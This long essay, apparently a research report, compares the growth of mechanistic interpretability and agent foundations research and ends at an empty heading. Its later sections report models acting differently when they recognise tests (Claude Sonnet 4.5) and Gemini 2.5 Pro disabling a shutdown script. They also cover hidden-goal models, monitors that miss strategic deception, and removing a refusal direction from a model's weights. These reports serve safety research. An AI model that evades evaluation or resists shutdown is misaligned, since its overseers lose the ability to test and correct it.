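In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda (2025) says the field is unusually easy to learn alone because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick feedback. He advises beginners to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on practice projects of one to five days each. He also advises them to try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours.

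This works because students can find many of their own mistakes. A student whose idea fails a patching test can have another idea ready before the weekly meeting. The mentor then handles the questions that can't be resolved with data, such as whether the problem is worth solving or whether something else could explain the result.

Nanda calls the ability to answer such questions research taste. He thinks it takes a long time to learn, because feedback is slow, but very little time to use. An expert can often tell within minutes that a project is heading for a dead end. A mentor who contributes this judgement while students run the experiments can therefore supervise several projects at once. LASR Labs, another London programme, goes further and puts three or four people on the same paper under one supervisor.

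Suppose a student in agent foundations proposes a definition of the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. No experiment will show that it is wrong. The mentor has to work out what the definition implies, look for a case where it gives an absurd answer, and decide whether the fault is fatal or the idea just needs another month of work. The student can help, but choosing revealing cases also takes taste. If each student's draft took the mentor four hours a week (an invented but plausible figure), the six hours that Nanda gives to eight people would be enough for one and a half students.

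Nanda's fellows aim to finish a paper, whereas the six-week residency that PIBBSS and Iliad offer mathematicians aims for a research proposal (call for applicants, *PIBBSS research residency 2026*). A good proposal may be the right goal for six weeks of theory, but it doesn't give the newcomer a result that an employer can assess, and someone has to judge whether the proposal is any good.

Quick results also make it easier to choose students. MATS (2026) found that information in people's applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rated them. A trial project may be a better guide. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looked at 23 applicants who had been through Nanda's training phase. The central filter had rejected 14 of them, yet mentors wanted eight of those. Nanda may have chosen some of the eight himself, so this is only weak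 evidence that the trial revealed talent the filter missed.

Theory is easier to supervise once its definitions are settled. A mentor can then assign a lemma, much as Nanda assigns a model, and the student will know whether the proof works. Iliad's mathematics exercises and Levine's open problems are of this kind. Supervision is hard before the definitions are settled, and much of agent foundations is still at that stage.

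The best evidence of a shortage of mentors in theory comes from the MATS admissions figures. Applicants could tick more than one track, and 687 ticked Theory, so interest was not obviously lacking. Mentors wanted 189 people across all tracks, but MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Those who had ticked Theory received 36 of the 126 offers but made up 39 of the 63 people waiting. Mentors had judged all 39 good enough to rank. Some of them may have been waiting for an empirical project, and the Theory track is much broader than agent foundations, but one would expect this pattern if theorists had found more suitable people than they could supervise.

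### Where the papers and posts are

Newcomers who finish training need somewhere to publish and someone to work for. Interpretability researchers held their own workshops at ICML in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025, and the *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*, which lists safety events, includes another at ICML in 2026. *An alignment journal features and policies* points out that workshop papers count for little in an academic career, but workshops bring together people who can review the subject. The main conferences had also accepted hundreds of interpretability papers by then. ML Anthology's page *Nanda, Neel* lists 46 publications, including at least five at ICLR in 2026.

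Universities also contribute supervisors whom alignment charities don't have to employ. David Bau's group at Northeastern University and Max Tegmark's at MIT had about 17 full-time equivalents between them in the September 2025 survey. Universities supply trainees too. Nine of the 33 people in four of Nanda's recent cohorts were doctoral students in machine learning or had just finished their doctorates. Figures for doctoral places are missing for all three research programmes, which is a serious gap because a professor with five doctoral students adds as much training capacity as a small fellowship.

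Research on ELK gained academic acceptance when it became experimental. ARC put its original report online without submitting it to a conference. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision", in which Burns and colleagues looked for representations of truth inside language models, was presented at ICLR in 2023.

Agent foundations papers are scattered across more venues. A short version of the logical induction work appeared in 2017 at TARK, a small conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge, and Critch published his theorem in a logic journal. Richens and Everitt presented their result about causal models at ICLR in 2024, so machine learning reviewers do not reject such theory on principle, though it helps if the theorem is about something they already study. Much of the rest appears on forums, where readers respond quickly. But according to *An alignment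 journal features and policies*, only the most popular work there can count on thorough expert review, and the experts get no academic credit for the time they spend on it.

A new journal, the Alignment Journal, is meant to fill that gap. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) describe reviewers' attention as the scarce resource and propose paying reviewers. The journal planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It welcomes agent foundations, impossibility theorems and any conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong", but will reject interpretability papers that only report findings about a model. Its editors include Vanessa Kosoy and professors at MIT and Stanford, whose names may reassure hiring committees.

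The journal will help some conceptual researchers more than others. When a reader asked about very speculative philosophy, the organisers replied that work with less objective standards could damage a new technical journal's reputation. The early stage of developing a concept, which takes up most of a mentor's time, is therefore also the least likely to lead to a publication. The journal also does not create academic posts. Daniel Murfet, another of the editors, left the equivalent of a tenured post in mathematics at the University of Melbourne and now works at Timaeus, a nonprofit. Alignment gained an experienced mathematician, but he gave up a job in which he could have trained doctoral students.

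New employers may matter as much as new venues. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus founded Sequent, a nonprofit with a portfolio of neglected alignment research.

### Whether mentors or growth came first

Interpretability had a few experienced researchers before it had training programmes. Olah's team published its early circuits work in 2020, and Nanda entered the field about a year later. By early 2023, when AXRP interviewed him, he was working independently and producing material to help others start. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. According to MATS, only Nanda's fellows had a month-long training curriculum, which suggests that interpretability already had techniques he could teach in a standard way. 80,000 Hours later said the field had grown from a small effort to hundreds of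 people in four years.

This order of events doesn't show whether mentors caused the growth or resulted from it. The size of the programmes is better evidence. Even if all 48 papers credited to MATS were about interpretability, they would be only 7% of the 657 in the conference dataset. Many alumni write their later papers for other employers, so MATS's real contribution is larger, but fellowships seem unlikely to account for most of the growth. The rest probably came from researchers at universities and companies, who could start work after reading the published methods.

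After the winter of 2023–24, MATS planned to make interpretability a smaller part of its portfolio. ARENA has kept each of its recent courses between 26 and 29 participants, with 29 in early 2026. The number of interpretability papers kept growing anyway, so by that time, at least, no single programme seems to have determined how fast the field grew.

MIRI's closure of its agent foundations team in 2024 is a poor test of any single cause, because MIRI removed the researchers, their salaries and any training they offered all at once. The first ILIAD conference took place the same year. Its size, compared with the eight positions left at active agent foundations groups, suggests that far more people cared about mathematical alignment than could make a living from it.

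Iliad's expansion is a better test, though it is too recent to have produced a result. In less than a year, Iliad has gone from offering no courses to offering one almost every month, while the subject has changed little. If a shortage of teaching held conceptual research back, noticeably more people should be publishing it by 2028. If the graduates mostly move into interpretability, as some PIBBSS fellows did, the shortage was probably of jobs or tractable problems. However, new journals and employers have appeared at the same time, so an increase in publishing would be difficult to attribute to the courses.

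### The growth condition with real figures

A field grows when *m* × *r*, the number of future mentors that each mentor trains in a year, is greater than *a*, the share of mentors who leave each year. No figures for *a* are available. But if *a* is constant, the average mentor stays for 1/*a* years, so the field grows if mentors stay, on average, for longer than 1/(*m* × *r*) years.

Assuming that each mentor takes part once a year, *m* for MATS was 63/20, or 3.15, in winter 2023–24 and about 120/100, or 1.2, in summer 2026. Nanda has had about 60 fellows in roughly four years, so his own *m* is about 15. The value of *r* is much less certain. Two of the 60, Conmy and Bloom, have clearly gone on to supervise others, which gives 3.3%. If we count all seven company researchers and both team leaders among the first 50 as able to mentor, *r* is 18%. PIBBSS had twelve fellows and at least nine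 mentors in 2024, and Liokumovich is the only fellow it mentions as a possible future supervisor.

| Case | m | r | m × r | Years a mentor must stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS mentor, low estimate | 1.2 | 3.3% | 0.04 | 25 |
| MATS mentor, high estimate | 3.15 | 18% | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| Nanda, low estimate | 15 | 3.3% | 0.50 | 2 |
| Nanda, high estimate | 15 | 18% | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| PIBBSS mentor, 2024 | 1.33 | 8.3% | 0.11 | 9 |

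The range for an ordinary MATS mentor is too wide to support a conclusion. Its value for *r* comes from Nanda's fellows, whom he selected with unusual care, and the range covers mentors from every branch of safety. The low estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out alumni who supervise colleagues or students without being listed on a programme's website, and recent fellows have had little time to become mentors. Nanda's figures are more informative. Even on the low estimate, he trains one new mentor every two years, and a small field needs only a few people like that. In a group of ten mentors made up of Nanda and nine others who each train 1.2 people a year, the average *m* is 2.6, more than twice what it would be without him.

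No such estimate is possible for agent foundations alone. The nearest substitute is the PIBBSS figure, which is generous because it is based on one person whose work was closer to interpretability. Eight of the nine PIBBSS mentors who answered the question thought it at least somewhat likely that they would want to mentor again, so willingness may not be the main difficulty. A mentor also needs an employer for those nine years. At the PIBBSS rate, the eight people left at active agent foundations groups after MIRI's closure would need nearly eight years to grow back to 18, even if all of them could mentor and none ever left.

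## What researchers say about the difference, and whether growth meant progress

Training figures measure how many people a field can teach, but they don't explain why newcomers choose it. Researchers have offered explanations, mostly in forum posts and comments. Most agree that interpretability attracted people because they could make visible progress on it, but they disagree about how valuable that progress was.

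### Why interpretability attracted people

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, by a forum writer called plex, gives a commercial explanation for interpretability's growth. Plex was surprised that the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak, until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Interpretability may have a similar hidden use. A company that can see inside its networks can find their inefficiencies and build better ones, so it has a reason to fund the research whether or not it makes AI safer.

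One commenter replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major advance in AI capabilities that would not have happened anyway. The commenter's simpler explanation was that interpretability researchers can make some progress, define a manageable project and soon find out whether it is working. Most other research that might help align very capable AI, the commenter said, has none of these advantages, and people find it miserable to do.

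Other commenters said interpretability is less risky for newcomers because it teaches skills that ordinary machine learning employers pay well for. They also said AI companies know how to judge the work, which may make them readier to let their staff mentor beginners. Another commenter questioned the direction of cause, since people who already like machine learning engineering may choose interpretability because it suits them. Another, who had talked to many people entering the field, thought they were drawn by cleaner projects and a subject that seems less strange to academics. In a later review of the post, plex acknowledged the points about jobs and companies' ability to judge the work, but mostly stood by the original claim.

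Commercial appeal probably explains only part of interpretability's growth. Training on human ratings was much more useful to companies, and research on it grew far faster than interpretability research did. Commercial appeal could still explain some of interpretability's lead over agent foundations, which is even less useful to product teams.

The job market matters because it gives people a fallback career, a reason the four conditions leave out. In the toy model of growth, transferable skills would bring in more newcomers but also make it easier for mentors to leave, so their net effect on growth could be positive or negative.

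### Wentworth's postmortem

In December 2024 John Wentworth, one of the two researchers behind natural latents, published a harsher account, *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he called a postmortem. It opens with an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because he can see there. Wentworth takes it as given that most alignment researchers show this "streetlight effect", working where progress is easy to see instead of where the important problem lies, and asks why.

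His main explanation is selection. In his example, Alice spends a few months on ELK, realises she is making no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal for AI systems to argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. He produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. They can see that Bob is making progress on something, but it is very hard to measure whether his work makes anyone safer.

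Selection can leave most of a field working on easy problems even if newcomers split evenly between hard and easy ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and that each year 90% of the people on hard problems give up, compared with 30% of those on easy ones. The field settles where departures equal arrivals, with about 111 people on hard problems (100/0.9) and 333 on easy ones (100/0.3). As Wentworth acknowledges, this would happen whether or not the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

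He adds a psychological explanation, using the example of Carol, who is also reading about ELK. She notices that tampering with a sensor can make a problem undetectable. She briefly wonders how anyone could manage without trusting the sensors, can't see where to start, and goes back to an easier version of the problem. She finds a reason for this only afterwards, such as that her work will help with near-term AI.

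Wentworth blames this on recruitment. He writes that student clubs connected with effective altruism mostly attract ordinary science undergraduates, but that it takes roughly the skill and knowledge of a physics postdoc to see how to start on the hard problems. He would recruit people at that level into a community largely separate from the current field.

The history of conceptual research fits the selection explanation better than the psychological one. Entrants to ARC's contest had to think about sensor tampering, because any proposal that didn't address it would fail, and several of the winners later published experiments. MIRI spent years on problems it considered central and then, like Alice, concluded that its main project was not working. Neither case shows whether more able people would have succeeded.

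Two later reviewers of the postmortem disagree about its value. One argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct preference for tractable problems, and disputes his description of MATS fellows' technical background. This reviewer also repeats commenter Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is poor but a few people do good work anyway, so alignment may be no worse than usual. The other reviewer finds the account of flinching and recruitment insightful, but thinks researchers with well-developed taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem directly.

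Wentworth praised the ILIAD conference as a gathering of researchers who could see routes into the hard problems, but even the people he praised were divided. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise it, objected that blanket dismissals of mainstream work were unfair and would make it harder to win support for theory. Adam Shai, another researcher who disagrees with much of the mainstream, thought that critics should do better work themselves. He added that turning an idea into an experiment or a concrete model is one of the main ways to avoid fooling oneself. If he is right, researchers can also judge their own work more reliably when it is in a form that outsiders can judge.

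### Pay, ambition and motivated reasoning

In May 2026, Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, wished that the typical safety researcher would choose more ambitious problems, but said jobs and funding discourage this. Grantmakers struggle to assess a proposal without short-term milestones, particularly when the applicant has no conventional record. Braun guessed that one independent researcher, Steven Byrnes, could earn at least ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company. He did not know whether grantmakers could easily fix this, and thought any research field probably has the same bias.

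Braun counts agent foundations and some mechanistic interpretability as ambitious work, but not minor improvements to sparse autoencoders. The pressure he describes therefore favours smaller questions within interpretability too.

Braun's own research shows how feedback can slow down as interpretability moves closer to the systems people use. He had estimated that better software tools could make his work three to five times faster, but he lowered that to between 1.5 and 2 times after his project switched from toy models to real ones. Experiments that had taken less than an hour now took more than three hours, and the results were harder to evaluate. Some of the quick feedback that made interpretability attractive therefore came from working with small models.

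Richard Ngo, who has worked at both Google DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks incentives also distorted researchers' reasoning. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that the future could go in so many ways that people can easily find a story in which their own project makes it slightly better. His main example is training on human ratings. Alignment researchers at three leading AI companies developed it partly in the name of safety, and it helped turn language models into popular products. Ngo admits that he joined OpenAI in large part because he wanted to be close to power.

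Ngo praises the early interpretability work of Olah's team at Anthropic, especially what it did before sparse autoencoders. He is also excited about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks that engineers have built without understanding intelligence. He thinks MIRI and Christiano both overlooked this possibility because they saw a theory of intelligence mainly as a way to build a safe AI from scratch.

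### How much the testimony can show

All these researchers have a stake in the answer. Wentworth's plan, for example, would bring in people suited to his own kind of research, and Braun works on interpretability that he might well call ambitious. Wentworth also admits that he is speculating about what other people think. None of these accounts is based on interviews with a representative group of newcomers, or with people who tried theory and left, whose reasons would be especially useful.

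The commenter who credited interpretability's popularity to traction and quick feedback was defending the field against a charge of commercial motives, while Wentworth was attacking it, yet they describe much the same mechanism. The commenter also often argues that alignment researchers work on what is easiest to study rather than what matters most. Since the two agree despite arguing opposite sides, quick feedback and manageable projects probably did draw people in. Their agreement doesn't show whether those people then did useful work, which has to be judged from the work itself.

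### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the leading teams in the field, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It was disappointed with the progress that it and others had made. Sparse autoencoders still left a large error when they reconstructed a network's activity, and networks compensated when researchers disabled a part, as GPT-2 small did when it lost its name movers. Newer AI systems also reason at length and use tools, so there is much more to explain.

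The team thinks it would have learned faster if it had measured its progress differently. It spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct a network's activity more accurately with fewer features. A perfect reconstruction would have been extremely useful, but nobody knew how useful a slightly smaller error was. The team learned far more when it tested autoencoders on practical tasks and found that they performed badly on several.

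It now starts from the outcome it wants and works back to a test that it can run. For example:

1. Developers need to be able to evaluate how well aligned future models are.
2. An evaluation can mislead them if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, so researchers need a way to stop this.
3. Future models are not available, so researchers take a current model that behaves differently in tests and try to suppress the difference.

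The third step is what the team calls a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for a goal researchers cannot yet study directly. Anthropic had already carried out this one. When its researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had got much better at recognising tests. The researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to being tested. When they subtracted that direction as the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

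The 8% figure calls for caution because an intervention like this can have side effects. Google DeepMind says a core difficulty is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from the model no longer treating the situation as a possible test. Some directions Anthropic tried stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it behave any worse. Still, the experiment gave Anthropic evidence that the 0% score made the model look better behaved than it was. Despite all the effort researchers had put into sparse autoencoders, they did no better at this task than the single pair of prompts.

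Sometimes the team did not need to look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied. The team now recommends starting with simple methods like this, and accepts that its broader programme is no longer strictly mechanistic interpretability.

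Jack Lindsey, who led the Sonnet work, puts less weight on proxy tasks, which he finds useful as a final check but not especially helpful during a project. The Sonnet experiment began when his team wondered what would happen if the model thought people were really using it. Google DeepMind thinks his team is unusually good at this kind of exploration but doubts that most researchers could do the same, because the team has excellent taste and is among the first to study each new Anthropic model.

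### Whether the conditions for growth pulled the field off course

Google DeepMind's account supports part of the streetlight objection. Reconstruction scores gave researchers quick feedback, many people could work separately on improving them, and reviewers could easily see the improvement. The conditions that helped the field grow therefore also made it easy to spend a long time on the wrong measure.

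But a field with experiments also has better ways to find its mistakes. The team found its own fairly quickly, and had made autoencoders a lower priority by March 2025. MIRI took about three years to give up on its new research directions, and even then could not tell what had gone wrong.

Proxy tasks can mislead researchers too. A lie detector might get a perfect score by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss every model that deceives people strategically. Google DeepMind therefore advises researchers to keep checking whether success on a task still reflects progress toward the real goal, and to replace the task if it doesn't. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* accepts that this kind of work can be useful but warns against confusing it with understanding. One of its examples is the activation oracle, a system that learns to answer questions about a model's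 internal activity. Its answers may help an investigator even if nobody knows how they relate to the model's reasoning.

The streetlight objection is strongest where no good proxy task exists. For such problems, Google DeepMind thinks it is usually best to wait until more capable models make better tests possible. That means working on problems that can already be tested, which is sensible if the range of testable problems keeps growing. Christiano and colleagues feared that it would not grow fast enough. The disagreement is about whether dangerous behaviour will appear early, in models that people can still study and control. Models began to recognise tests while researchers could still detect this and partly correct for it, but more subtle kinds of deception may give no such warning.

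The projects that made interpretability easy to join also count for less under the new strategy. Google DeepMind no longer considers toy models or GPT-2 small among the most useful subjects, because findings there may be quirks that don't carry over to advanced systems. It holds such projects to a higher standard, and a newly traced circuit in a small model will no longer impress this team by itself. However, the simple methods it prefers need little computing power, and it tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is promising, so a student can probably still get quick feedback.

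### Whether interpretability was a poor investment

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott were more negative in AI Frontiers in May 2025. They described the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade and wanted the field to receive fewer resources.

They also gave a theoretical reason to expect failure. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and a system is often most dangerous in the rare cases it omits. As evidence that simple explanations fail, they cited a 2021 study of the language model BERT. Researchers found a neuron that seemed to respond to a clear pattern in one collection of sentences but responded to something else in another.

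This argument works better against complete reverse-engineering than against narrower aims. A doctor can find a tumour without explaining every cell, and an evaluator may need to know only whether a model represents its situation as a test. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that nobody can stop AI progress but that people can influence the order in which things are built. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that an MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active but does not trace thoughts neuron by neuron, so the comparison favours a different kind of research.

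They prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks has worked on this method, so he too has a stake in the debate. The later Sonnet experiment partly supports him, because the successful intervention was much closer to representation engineering than to tracing a circuit. But interpretability researchers carried it out, drawing on their experience of working inside models, so it also counts against his claim that the field had produced almost nothing. Much of the credit may belong to the people the field trained, and little to its original theory.

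### People, results and safety

Interpretability has gained people and papers, and it has also produced discoveries, though these are harder to count. Google DeepMind's examples include evidence that language models plan ahead internally, and that they represent whether they know anything about a particular person or thing. When researchers altered that representation, a model would make up answers it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answer to a simple question. Some outsiders are still unconvinced. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that success stories were multiplying quickly, but that interpretability researchers were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

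Some results have direct uses in safety. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who did not know the goal practised finding it. Sparse autoencoders proved useful for this kind of search. In a project that Google DeepMind researchers supervised, Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and their colleagues stopped a model from learning a misleading clue that appeared in every training example. They did this by removing the related directions from the model's internal activity, without changing the data. Developers can also use linear probes as monitors that need little computation.

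These uses fall well short of the original hope, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes as finding the circuits responsible for dishonesty and other bad behaviour and redesigning them. In the Sonnet experiment, researchers changed the model's behaviour with a very incomplete idea of what was happening inside it. Interpretability can also make AI less safe. Researchers have found that a model's refusals can depend on a single direction in its activity, so anyone with the model's weights can remove that direction and make it answer harmful requests.

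Supporters can defend interpretability work as useful marginal progress, since one more researcher may do more good on a problem where people are making progress than on one where nobody knows how to begin. Supporters of theory can use the same reasoning to argue the opposite, because agent foundations has so few people that one more could make a larger difference. Ngo distrusts this way of deciding because the people making these choices influence one another. If a thousand researchers each correctly conclude that one more person on interpretability would help a little, they may leave almost nobody working on the hardest problems. He recommends that researchers choose as if deciding for a much wider group, and that they favour subjects that reward deep investigation.

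How much interpretability's growth took away from other alignment work depends on what its researchers would have done otherwise. By 2026 most safety papers at the leading conferences had no traced connection to safety organisations or their funders. Many of the people who wrote them would probably have studied another part of machine learning, so their choice took little away from alignment. A loss is more plausible among people who entered the field to work on safety, especially those with the mathematical ability that agent foundations needs. But agent foundations could not have employed many of them, because its active groups had so few positions.

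Google DeepMind concluded that sparse autoencoders were useful, but not useful enough to justify how much the field had invested in them. The same seems true of much of interpretability's growth. Interpretability has probably made AI somewhat safer, mainly because some researchers already knew how to work with a model's internals when practical problems appeared, such as models recognising that they were being tested. It has not yet produced a reliable way to establish that a model is safe.

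## Theoretical agendas that changed how they work

Interpretability and conceptual research differ in subject, founders, funders and methods, so comparing them can't isolate a single cause. A research group that changes its methods while keeping much the same aim is closer to an experiment. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which posed the ELK problem, made such a change in 2025. It had spent years trying to explain the behaviour of neural networks mathematically, and that year it set a target score for its work to beat.

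### The matching sampling principle

ARC wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Suppose developers have a detector that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Its average over all inputs is the probability of a catastrophe. The usual way to estimate this average is to run the system on many randomly sampled inputs and count the catastrophes. With N samples, the expected squared error is the variance of the detector's output divided by N. But if a catastrophe happens once in a trillion inputs, a billion samples will almost certainly contain none.

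ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how understanding a system could help. Suppose inspecting the detector shows that it returns 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring the conditions separately would take about a million runs each, or 3 million in total.

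The estimate would still be rough, because a million runs would contain only about one case of each condition. Wrongly assuming that the conditions are independent would cause a far larger error. If all three always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

ARC's matching sampling principle extends this idea to every neural network. It is a conjecture that for any network design there is an estimator, G, that can estimate the network's average output whatever its weights are. G receives the weights and an explanation of how they work, which may be about as long as the list of weights. For any error tolerance ε, G must meet three requirements:

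1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what sampling 1/ε² inputs would achieve.
3. It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, G gets roughly the time of 10,000 runs and must be at least as accurate as an estimate from 10,000 samples.

A mechanistic estimator works out its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes ten binary digits as input, which allows 1,024 possible inputs. A simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, but it returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/1,024, or about 0.1, until it was given an explanation of why the network keeps returning 1. This approach suits a deceptive AI, whose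 behaviour in tests is a bad guide to its behaviour elsewhere, though it seems perverse for ordinary software.

ARC wants a complete explanation of the network for an algorithm to use, whether or not people can understand it. It expects the explanation to be a mathematical object as large as the network and perhaps as incomprehensible. Most interpretability researchers instead want a partial explanation that a person can follow.

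ARC's first version of the principle had a loophole that let the explanation simply state the answer. The current version gives the network a second input, chosen at random, and requires G to match sampling on average over the possible values of that input. A short explanation generally has no room to list the answer for every value. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", though it says its researchers agree well enough on what counts for the principle to guide their work.

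### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC began with untrained networks, whose weights are random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of such networks without running them on any inputs. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

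The simplest case is a single unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If its input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, calculus shows that its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

In a wide network, each unit adds up signals from hundreds of others, and such sums also roughly follow a bell curve. The algorithm can therefore apply similar formulas layer by layer. Because the bell curve is only an approximation, the algorithm also tracks how pairs of units vary together, how lopsided their values are, and so on up to a chosen order K. These statistics are called cumulants, and the method is called cumulant propagation. Wu and colleagues predicted that its squared error would shrink in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the number of units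 in each layer. They tested this against a reference built from about 17 billion samples, and the method's errors on large networks closely followed the predicted curve.

They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error tolerance, the best version of the algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling. In experiments with 256 units per layer, its advantage was around 1,000-fold for networks with two hidden layers and between 10-fold and 100-fold for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, it fell behind sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Its weakness on deeper networks is serious because modern AI systems have many layers.

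The results for rare events are closer to what ARC needs. Wu and colleagues changed the final step so that the average output equaled the probability that a number exceeded a threshold. With the same amount of computation as their algorithm, sampling allowed about 5,700 runs, so it was worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,700. Their algorithm had a typical error under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that and still beat the other methods for events almost 10,000 times rarer.

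These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. In running time, ARC's code, which its researchers had not tuned for speed, was often slower than sampling. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, and this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

ARC had already described cumulant propagation in 2022. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, its researchers would not have found the details that make the method accurate if they had not set out to beat sampling. One of these details is a correction for repeated units. As a network gets wider, the covariance between two different units shrinks but the variance of a single unit does not, so an approximation that works for pairs can cause large errors for single units. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, the error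 no longer shrank as width increased, as their analysis had predicted.

ARC says it previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its methods were good enough. ARC is judging its own history, and nobody knows what it would have found without the new goal. But its account is specific, and it suggests that a score improved the theory itself as well as making it more attractive to outsiders.

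### Work that other people can take over

The principle also let ARC divide its research. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, calls the work "extremely parallelizable" because each kind of computation needs its own estimator. One academic could extend the results to transformers, the design behind current language models, while another studied Turing machines and a third worked on a problem from condensed matter physics. In 2025 ARC itself worked on several such problems, including estimating the chance that a random logical formula is true. Contestants for the ELK prize, by contrast, had all attempted the same problem and often arrived at the same ideas.

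In May 2026 ARC opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions. Contestants had until 17 October to submit a program that takes the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations.

| | ELK prize, 2022 | White-Box Estimation Challenge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Propose a way to train an honest AI | Estimate the average outputs of a random network |
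| Main judge | ARC's researchers | A program that measures error and computation |
| What earned credit | Surviving the known counterexamples, or needing a new one | Any improvement in the score |
| Entries | 197 proposals | 139 ranked entrants in the second phase by 10 September |
| Prize money | $274,000 paid | $150,000 offered |

Human judgement was still needed for the $20,000 prize that AIcrowd listed for the entry whose ideas do most for ARC's research. But most contestants could learn how good an idea was without asking anyone at ARC.

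504aldo, a contestant who was around tenth in the second phase, described the work in unusual detail in *Everything we tried*. 504aldo began with a simple version of ARC's method and improved the score 73-fold, from 3.93 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.40 × 10⁻⁹, where lower is better. The final score was more than 200 times better than sampling alone achieved. The contestant also published the code and a list of 25 failed ideas, explaining why each one did not work.

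Others quickly built on this work. One reader counted 13 exact copies of the entry under other people's names. Another contestant changed a single setting and climbed fourteen places. A third looked for a pattern that 504aldo had reported in the cumulants, did not find it, and asked whether they had both measured the same thing. They had measured different things, but the third contestant also noticed a labelling mistake in the original post, which 504aldo corrected. These strangers were extending and checking one another's research without supervision from ARC, much as interpretability students can.

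### Progress on the score or on the problem

The contest also produced progress that ARC had not been looking for. ARC allowed any method but strongly expected the best ones to be mechanistic. In the first phase, which used networks with 32 layers, the best entries tended to be variations on sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains that for the second phase the organisers halved the number of layers and made each layer four times as wide to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

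The change was reasonable for a contest meant to develop mechanistic methods. But it means 504aldo's 200-fold advantage over sampling applies to a kind of network the organisers chose partly because it suits ARC's approach. The first phase is better evidence about deep networks, and sampling did better there.

jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, summarises what the contestants learned. One of them proved that, in an idealised version of the task, no fixed set of up to 66,048 equally or unequally weighted sample points could beat a known construction by more than about 0.02%, as long as no weight was negative. This is an elegant result about sampling, the method ARC hopes to replace. Two entries had scores better than any published technique could explain, and they disappeared from the leaderboard after a final rescoring without a public explanation. In the second phase,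 the organisers banned any computation that their counter could not measure.

Some of 504aldo's later gains came from faster matrix multiplication, which improved the score without making the estimates more accurate. A scored contest can therefore lead people away from its purpose, as reconstruction scores did in work on sparse autoencoders. ARC's score has one advantage over reconstruction scores, because it compares estimates with a right answer that nobody doubts, the network's average output. More accurate estimates could still turn out to be useless for alignment.

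### What ARC still cannot specify

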